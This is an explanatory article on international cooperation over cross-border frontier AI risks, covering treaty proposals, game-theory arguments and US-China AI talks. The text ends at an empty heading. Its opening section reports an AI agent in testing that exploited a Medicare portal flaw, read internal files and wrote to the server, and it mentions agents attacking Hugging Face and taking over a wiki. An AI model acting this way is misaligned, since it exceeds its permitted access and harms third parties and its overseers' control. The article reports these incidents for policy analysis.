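# International cooperation on frontier AI risks that cross borders

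## What makes a frontier AI risk a cross-border problem

International cooperation on frontier AI risks covers the treaties, standards, institutions and promises through which governments and companies try to stop advanced AI systems in one country from doing serious harm in another. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That line moves as models improve, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by Chinese and foreign experts, sets no minimum model size or amount of computing. It also includes agents built on these models, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. A firm can build a frontier model in one country, run it on chips in a second and cause harm in a third, so no single government controls the whole chain.

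### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the US company OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent and had set it to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

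OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August. The record came from a review of past test and training runs, which the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models, in July. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach and at least 29 days after that internal record, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff found the message in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, heard of the breach nine days after the email.

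Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 24 September and said the delay had deeply disappointed him, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Members asked why nobody had called a minister. Kwon replied that staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. He added that OpenAI now monitored training runs in real time and had warned New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

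The damage was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI said the agent had reached information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI concluded from its own review that the agent opened no patient records. Marles also described the agents' contact with three other websites, including the Institute's, as entirely normal, which fits poorly with the failed attempt in the later timeline.

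In this case the United States was the source state, the country where the risky activity takes place or whose firm carries it out. Australia was the affected state, the country where the harm falls. Australia can punish hacking after the event, but it had no say over how a US company tested a model, and a rule on AI products sold in Australia would not have covered a model that was not yet on sale. Australian officials learned of the breach from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required the company to disclose such incidents. Whether international law required the US government to prevent the breach, or to give notice of it, is a separate question.

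Kwon's assurance of faster notice in future is a non-binding commitment, which is a public promise by a state or firm that creates no legal obligation. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, whatever its title. One example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In late 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 leaders' summit of November 2027, but its name does not determine whether it would be binding.

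### How the risks cross borders

The Medicare breach is one pattern among several, and the patterns call for different remedies.

Misuse from abroad occurs when a person in one country uses a model built in another to harm victims in a third. Britain may have had such a case late in 2026. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions pointed to AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, so the attack may turn out to be domestic. An affected state in this position knows the victim but not the attacker, the model or the country whose firm could cut off the attacker's access. Much of the power to prevent misuse lies in the source state, where developers decide which requests a model refuses and which customers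 they serve.

When a system acts outside its operator's control, there is no attacker for threats of retaliation to deter. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Medicare's files, and the company did not know about the incident for weeks. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki in 2026. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* says the company discussed that incident publicly only after Reuters had reported it. Such cases call for better containment and monitoring by the developer, followed by quick notice to whoever the system has reached. Many governments are poorly placed to pass such a notice on. The World Internet Conference experts assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They saw particularly clear gaps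 in the exchange of risk information across borders.

A race between countries can create risk across borders even without a cross-border attack. Each government fears that a rival will reach some decisive capability first, so it lets its developers shorten their tests. This raises the chance of a serious accident for everyone, including countries that build no frontier models. The evidence is thinner for this pattern than for the other two because it rests on forecasts and reasoning about incentives. IBTimes UK reported that Britain's AI Security Institute remained "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that, on the current course, capabilities could advance beyond people's ability to oversee them. The patterns also reinforce one another. For example, a company in a hurry is more likely to miss an agent that breaks out.

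### Why national rules fall short

Governments regulate dangerous industries at home, but a hypothetical example shows how that can fall short for AI. Suppose a source state can require its developers to take a precaution that costs 4 units. The precaution would reduce expected harm (the probability of each possible accident multiplied by its size, then added up) by 10 units, 3 at home and 7 abroad.

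Suppose a precaution would cost the state where a risk originates 4 and avoid 10 of harm, 30% of it to that state's own people. The world as a whole would gain 10 − 4 = 6, but the source state would pay 4 to avoid 0.3 × 10 = 3 of harm to its own people, a net loss of 1, so it declines. Economists call the other 7 an externality, an effect on people who have no part in the decision. In general, a self-interested state takes a precaution when its share of the avoided harm is larger than the cost divided by the total harm avoided, here 4/10, or 40%. National rules therefore address part of the problem. If the precaution cost 2, the source state would adopt it unprompted, and foreigners would benefit without paying.

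The affected states could pay the source state to act. They would gain 7 in total, and any payment above 1 would leave the source state better off than doing nothing. Such a bargain is fairly easy to strike when there is only one affected state. But if there are seven and each would gain 1, a state that covered the whole shortfall alone would gain nothing on balance, and each would rather the other six paid. A national government solves this problem by taxing everyone. No such authority exists between countries, so an agreement has to give each party its own reason to join and stay.

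Some ways around this difficulty require no payment. Part of the cost of 4 may come from losing ground to foreign competitors. If they took the same precaution, the cost might fall to 2, and the source state would then act out of self-interest. An affected state with a large market can also set conditions for entry, as the European Union has done in its AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. Fortune reported that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI on the German wiki but would not say when. Australia, which has a much smaller market to bargain with, waited at least 29 days from OpenAI's internal record.

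The arithmetic also assumes everyone agrees that the precaution would cut expected harm by 10. An official who thinks it would cut expected harm by only 3 will believe it costs the world more than it saves, and no way of dividing the cost will change that official's mind. Much of the disagreement over international AI rules is about how much precautions would reduce expected harm.

### Five kinds of shared problem

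Economists would call safety from a runaway AI system a global public good, because no country can be excluded from it and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, argued in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that countries fail to provide such goods for different reasons, so different goods need different institutions. His *Why cooperate?* (2007) gives a chapter to each of five kinds. Barrett's own examples include vaccines, the ozone layer and air traffic. The AI examples here apply his scheme but are not his.

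**Single-best-effort** goods need only one supplier. If one institute worked out a reliable test of whether a model will break out of its test environment, and published it, every country could use it. The polio vaccines' benefit to the United States alone exceeded their cost, and the rest of the world received the knowledge too. When the cost exceeds the benefit to any one country, a group can share it, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN. Such an agreement is mostly about who pays and whether the results are open to all, and states that stay out do no damage. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, adds that even these goods tend to be undersupplied, because governments able to supply them would rather someone else paid.

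Other risks are **weakest-link** problems, in which the least careful participant sets the level of safety for everyone. If every developer but one trains its models to refuse help with making a pathogen, an attacker will use the remaining developer's models. Barrett lists defence against bioterrorism as an example, since a pathogen released in any country threatens every other. Protection requires nearly complete participation, and he doubts that an ordinary treaty, which states can choose whether to join, is the right tool. The World Health Organization's regulations instead bind every member that does not expressly reject them. Some countries will also lack the means to comply, so rich states have a selfish reason to pay for those countries' inspectors and training. As chips and models spread, more participants can become the weakest link.

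Some risks depend on countries' **combined effort**, wherever the contributions come from. The volume of AI-assisted cybercrime is an example. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though he gave no breakdown. Each country that makes its AI providers cut off criminal customers lowers the total somewhat, but most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, so each does too little. Criminals can also move to providers in laxer countries, much as polluting industry moves when only some states regulate it. An agreement therefore has to set what each party contributes, provide for measuring it, and deal with criminals who switch countries. It can do without small states at first, just as Monaco's emissions hardly matter in Anomaly's example from climate policy.

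The race between states is a problem of mutual restraint. In a second invented example, two states each choose whether to finish testing a powerful model before they deploy it. If both test, each scores 3. If both rush, each scores 1. If only one rushes, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever the rival does, rushing scores higher (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both rush and end with 1 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it, because each side does best by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. An agreement needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty that the other parties would carry out. Barrett points out that the more severe a penalty is, the more it usually hurts those who impose it, and the less credible it becomes.

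If an untested system is likely to harm its own country first, rushing alone might yield 2 instead of 4. Each state would then prefer to test as long as it trusted the other to test as well, so the problem would be one of coordination rather than enforcement. Barrett drew the same distinction for smallpox, where eradication takes coordination if the last country with the disease gains by eliminating it, and enforcement if it does not. People who disagree over whether rival powers can restrain themselves on AI often disagree about the payoff from rushing alone.

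Some coordination agreements nearly enforce themselves. Pilots and air traffic controllers need a common language, and once English is the standard, nobody gains by leaving it. AI developers have no such standard for incidents. After the wiki affair, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI. A shared form that defines an incident, rates its severity and identifies which office to notify would save each party trouble, and a technical body could write it without inspectors or penalties. Such a form would have spared Services Australia some of the delay over a message in the wrong inbox, but it would not have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI sent the message. A company that expects embarrassment has a reason to keep quiet however good the form is, so a duty to report needs some of the enforcement that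 mutual restraint needs.

Barrett's scheme assumes that countries want the good in question. Anomaly objected that Barrett extended it to human rights and human cloning, where people disagree about what is good, and he urged readers to distinguish what everybody desires from what is desirable according to some moral theory. His warning also applies to AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped to negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had asked during the talks whether "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. She now sees more agreement that risk needs to be discussed. Governments can still disagree, however, about whether a limit on frontier development is a public good or a barrier to entry.

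### The competing views

People who disagree about what to do fall into six groups. The first wants a binding treaty that limits development. The second wants narrow agreements between the United States and China, such as a line for warning each other of serious incidents. The third wants a coalition of willing states to set common standards, the fourth wants international bodies open to every state, and the fifth would rely on joint arrangements among the AI companies. The sixth opposes international regulation altogether. The groups also disagree about which of Barrett's problems frontier AI mainly poses, and about matters of fact: what existing law already requires, how long agreements take, whether they change what states do, whether anyone can check compliance, and how far the spread of chips and models will outpace whatever governments agree.

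## The case for a binding treaty that limits development

Supporters of a binding treaty argue that an AI system much more capable than people could do irreversible harm worldwide, wherever it was built. They believe no state will stop building towards such a system while its rivals continue. They conclude that the leading states must bind each other to stop and prevent others from continuing in their place.

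Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, wrote this argument out as a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. That could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

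### The argument and its premises

Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend for it. Training automatically sets hundreds of billions of numerical values inside a model, and nobody can adjust them by hand to install a goal. Developers still fail at easier tasks, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its restrictions. If a superintelligent system had goals that conflicted with human survival, people would not get a second chance to align it. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less probable.

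That 10% figure is based on opinion. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. An official who puts the chance at 0.1% will think the same treaty worth a hundredth as much. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* points out that in April 2026 the US company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. That is evidence of danger, but it does not settle how likely an extremely bad outcome is, because countries can recover from most cyberattacks.

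Societies usually handle dangerous technologies by building defences. Scher and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, and attackers may strike before an eventually successful defence is ready. Their argument is persuasive for biological weapons, their main example, but more speculative for advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation, which they also mention.

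Their estimates support the claim that a country achieves little by pausing alone. If the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, urges the United States to pause immediately, but it does not expect any country to risk its advantage for long unless others pause too.

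States can still have selfish reasons for restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that adversaries who saw American AI as a severe threat might take extreme preventive action. The United States could reduce that risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. But a government could do this while continuing to train larger models, so the proposal does not show that any state would stop development alone.

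Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on what a state gains by cheating. In the earlier two-state example, each state scores 3 if both test, 1 if both rush and 0 if it tests alone. If a state believes the other will test with probability p, it scores 3p on average by testing. If rushing alone scores 2, rushing averages 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Testing is then better whenever p exceeds one half, and inspections could make a state that confident. If rushing alone scores 4, rushing averages 1 + 3p, which is higher than 3p however much the states trust each other. A treaty would then need penalties as well as inspections.

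The two governments must also agree on terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The MIRI draft applies the same limits to both countries and openly gives up the US lead, which makes it easier to propose to China but harder to defend in the US. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. Anyone who sees that power mainly as protection would consider giving up a lead a serious loss.

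American voters may be more willing than their president to limit AI development. After the November 2026 congressional elections, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He also described President Donald Trump as strongly opposed to binding AI regulation. Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds majorities, but it cannot ratify a treaty without him.

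### The MIRI draft, article by article

Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. It also bans activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would produce it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because no inspector could safely test a system against that definition, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

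Under Article III, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, which can later admit others. The council acts by consensus, so each government has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Its director-general can change a training limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days without the council's approval. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the two leaders. Taiwan needs special treatment because its company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it already does for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without being a party.

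Articles IV and V of the draft contain most of its numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies. The draft measures chips against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
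| Training below those bans | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, plus approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above the capacity of 16 H100s | Registration and a move to a monitored site within 120 days; register updated every 90 days |
| Moving registered chips | Any transfer | 14 days' notice and approval |

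The ban starts at a level of training compute that developers had already passed. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold. Parties could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They call their numbers best guesses. The Technical Body could authorise larger training runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

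The chip limit makes the training limit harder to evade. At half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape registration could therefore do some unmonitored training but would struggle to reach the banned level. At the same speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass it in under three hours. Article VII therefore requires continuous monitoring at registered sites, and operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories and lets the council cap annual production, so that no party can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

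Compute limits also weaken as training methods improve. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to about a third each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a week of training on 16 H100s would then achieve what took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better general training methods, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

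To check compliance with the limits on research, Article IX has US and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, but around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Research is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea in private, whereas large data centres can be detected by their size and power use.

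By default, parties would not sell AI chips or the equipment to make them to countries outside the agreement. Members could normally buy chips, which gives countries a reason to join. If an outsider pursued superintelligence anyway, parties could impose sanctions and then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. An agreement binds only states that consent to it, so the draft relies on coercion against the rest. Barrett's warning about penalties applies here, because penalizing a nuclear-armed outsider could harm the parties so much that the outsider would doubt the threat.

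The draft borrows many of its tools from arms control. But according to a Foreign Affairs article, which Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* summarises in Russian, governments can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI, and private companies with commercial reasons to hurry do most AI development. Scher and colleagues accept that precedents show governments can adopt such measures but do not guarantee that the measures would work for AI.

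### Plan A and narrower limits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence but still developing it. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). They present their recommendation, Plan A, as a detailed scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance to about the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035, and resume development in 2040. Without the agreement, the authors expect superintelligence in 2030.

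Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at its most basic level, an arms control deal that lets each country take time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners. Plan A would also make AI companies more open about their research. The MIRI draft would halt development before AI could automate AI research, whereas Plan A would let governments study much more capable systems before pausing, and safety researchers could learn from them.

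The choice between limiting development now and pausing it later, as Plan A proposes, depends on whether governments can recognise the right moment to stop. Scher and colleagues doubt they can, because developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones. While governments wait, chips also spread and states may build secret data centres. Plan A provides useful knowledge at an acceptable risk if gradual progress gives clear warnings, but its pause could come too late if an important capability arrives suddenly.

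Proposals for red lines are narrower, because they would prohibit only certain capabilities or types of AI behaviour. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr urge middle powers to establish clear international red lines for frontier development, with the Geneva AI summit of June 2027 in view (summarised in PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would affect development only when models came too close to causing global threats. A network of AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the two countries to trust each other.

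Governments that doubt that AI poses an extinction risk could still accept a treaty that stops development at a set capability threshold, since it would restrict them little until a model approached that threshold. The signatories would then have to agree that a model had reached it, just when they had more to lose by stopping. A compute threshold avoids much of that dispute because inspectors can count operations, although it may block harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need little compute.

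Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) turns from the case for restraint to its design, and argues that states could verify, report on and audit constraints on frontier AI. The argument rests on each country's self-interest, so a government could accept it without sharing MIRI's view of alignment. Like the draft, the model needs checks that a suspicious rival would believe.

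Another group would build the limit into hardware. In October 2026 more than two dozen academics proposed ending production of chips that can train frontier models and making inference-only chips instead, which run existing models but are of little practical use for training. Wesley Holliday, one of the academics, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause might last 10 years. Inspectors would have less to check on the new chips than under MIRI's rules. But chips already in data centres could still train models, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing stocks.

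### How a limit should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None had criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Most of their exit rules deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. This gap matters little for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But many supporters of a limit on AI want the technology eventually, so they need a way to decide when to lift the limit.

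Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting restrictions: alignment researchers with years of proven success, consensus that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to carry development forward. They leave the details open. Because each council member has a veto, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the other was satisfied. One commenter on *New report*, a LessWrong post about the draft, discussed the objection that the draft has no exit plan. The commenter doubted that Plan A had more of one, since the governing body in MIRI's draft could change the rules. Plan A does give a date, but that date is part of a scenario and isn't evidence that the safety work will be finished by then.

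Finke argues that a good condition for relaxing a limit should, in order of importance, track the real level of risk, leave states some freedom to change their minds, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. These qualities conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies could prepare to start racing the day it arrives. A council of experts could assess the risk directly, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts and resent being overruled.

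A treaty without a withdrawal clause would still be hard to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, or all the parties agree. The convention also allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks those conditions might be met if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

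He recommends limiting development for a fixed period. The parties would set up an organisation at the start, and when the period ends, it would specify the conditions under which development could safely go ahead. Until then, a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories could respond if an outsider started building one. A departing member that already had data centres would not need to build one, so the notice would protect the remaining parties only if inspectors stayed at its sites until the four months ran out.

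### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A long halt could delay medical and economic gains, and Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits among the drawbacks of their plan. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. That would preserve some of these benefits, but more capable general models might do things that specialised ones cannot, and the loss would grow if the halt lasted decades.

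Plan A has a stronger answer because it allows more progress before its pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, says in its introduction that economic growth in the scenario would still roughly double every year. Only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that enjoying AI's abundance required avoiding its risks. His reply depends on his estimate of those risks, and someone who thinks they are small will see the years from 2035 to 2040 as an expensive delay.

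Critics also fear that a treaty would give governments dangerous powers to track chips, watch researchers and shut down data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They estimate that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it, with little to stop them from making their power permanent. To limit abuse of the treaty's powers, Scher and colleagues propose keeping them legally narrow, with transparency and multilateral controls.

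This is a reasonable reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It is weaker for someone who does not, because the surveillance would begin immediately and the danger might never arrive. It also barely addresses the concerns of countries without a seat on the Executive Council. At the start, the American and Chinese governments could each block changes to rules on computing and research that everyone else would have to follow.

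## The case for limited agreements between the United States and China

Supporters of limited agreements between the United States and China would start with dangers that both governments already want to avoid, without trying to restrict the rest of their competition. A treaty such as MIRI's would instead require the two governments to agree on inspections, chip production and training limits before either gained anything. Supporters of limited agreements argue that the two countries have most of the world's frontier AI capability, that rivals can cooperate where neither benefits from an accident, and that small agreements build the contacts and habits needed for larger ones.

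The evidence that the United States and China lead in AI capability is fairly solid. Scher and colleagues estimated that if both countries paused, a third country would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin cite a Stanford count of notable models released in 2025, which attributes 59 to US developers and one to British developers. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the developers that matter, without requiring a conference of nearly 200 states.

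Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, warns of shared dangers. A government could misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation, and small groups could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. One of the centre's scholars, whose views are summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and prefers technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises, work on shared terms and a way to communicate about incidents. Preventing misread accidents is close to a pure coordination problem, since neither side wants an accidental war. Keeping models from terrorists is harder, because each government has to police its own companies and bear the burden of doing so.

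There is less evidence for the argument, made by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*, that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which US and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

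### From Geneva to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to Xu and Yang (2024) in China Daily, but they seem to have wanted different things from it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a US team under the National Security Council and the State Department that treated AI as a specialised security matter. China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks.

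That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Their shared position doesn't specify how far software may interpret warning data or recommend a response. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify red lines that both could accept. Sun Chenghao, a scholar there, has proposed extending the Biden-Xi position to other nuclear powers.

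The AI talks lapsed after one friendly meeting. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks, and Xinhua reported the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*.

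During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. The two governments described the agreement in separate texts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council also published it. The table compares the two texts and adds the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported in November.

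| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology (September) | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |
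| Military AI (November) | Bessent on television: no major military operation without a human involved | AI should always remain under human control; no specific limits on military systems |

The dialogue and the channel are the firmest parts of the 2026 record because both governments published nearly the same words about them, though they are still non-binding commitments. Trump's use of "super intelligence" as a new name for AI is less settled. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied his claim that Xi liked the name. MIRI's draft treaty uses the term in a much stronger sense, in which no "SI incident" has yet happened. The negotiators can easily resolve this ambiguity if they notice it before the first urgent message.

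The leaders also differed in how much they wanted from the talks. Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026), Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Alongside the AI items, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

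In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the dialogue meeting, which had not yet taken place. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences.

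Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described the scope once as "any military decisions" and once, in the same interview, as any "major military operation". The second description is much narrower, since armies make thousands of minor decisions in a day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says that Washington has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

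The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for lasting human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it. Until Beijing publishes it, the military understanding is weaker evidence of agreement than the narrower nuclear statement of 2024, which both governments put in writing.

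The two presidents have another chance to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Neither government appeared to have announced a new AI agreement by early December.

### Two Cold War precedents

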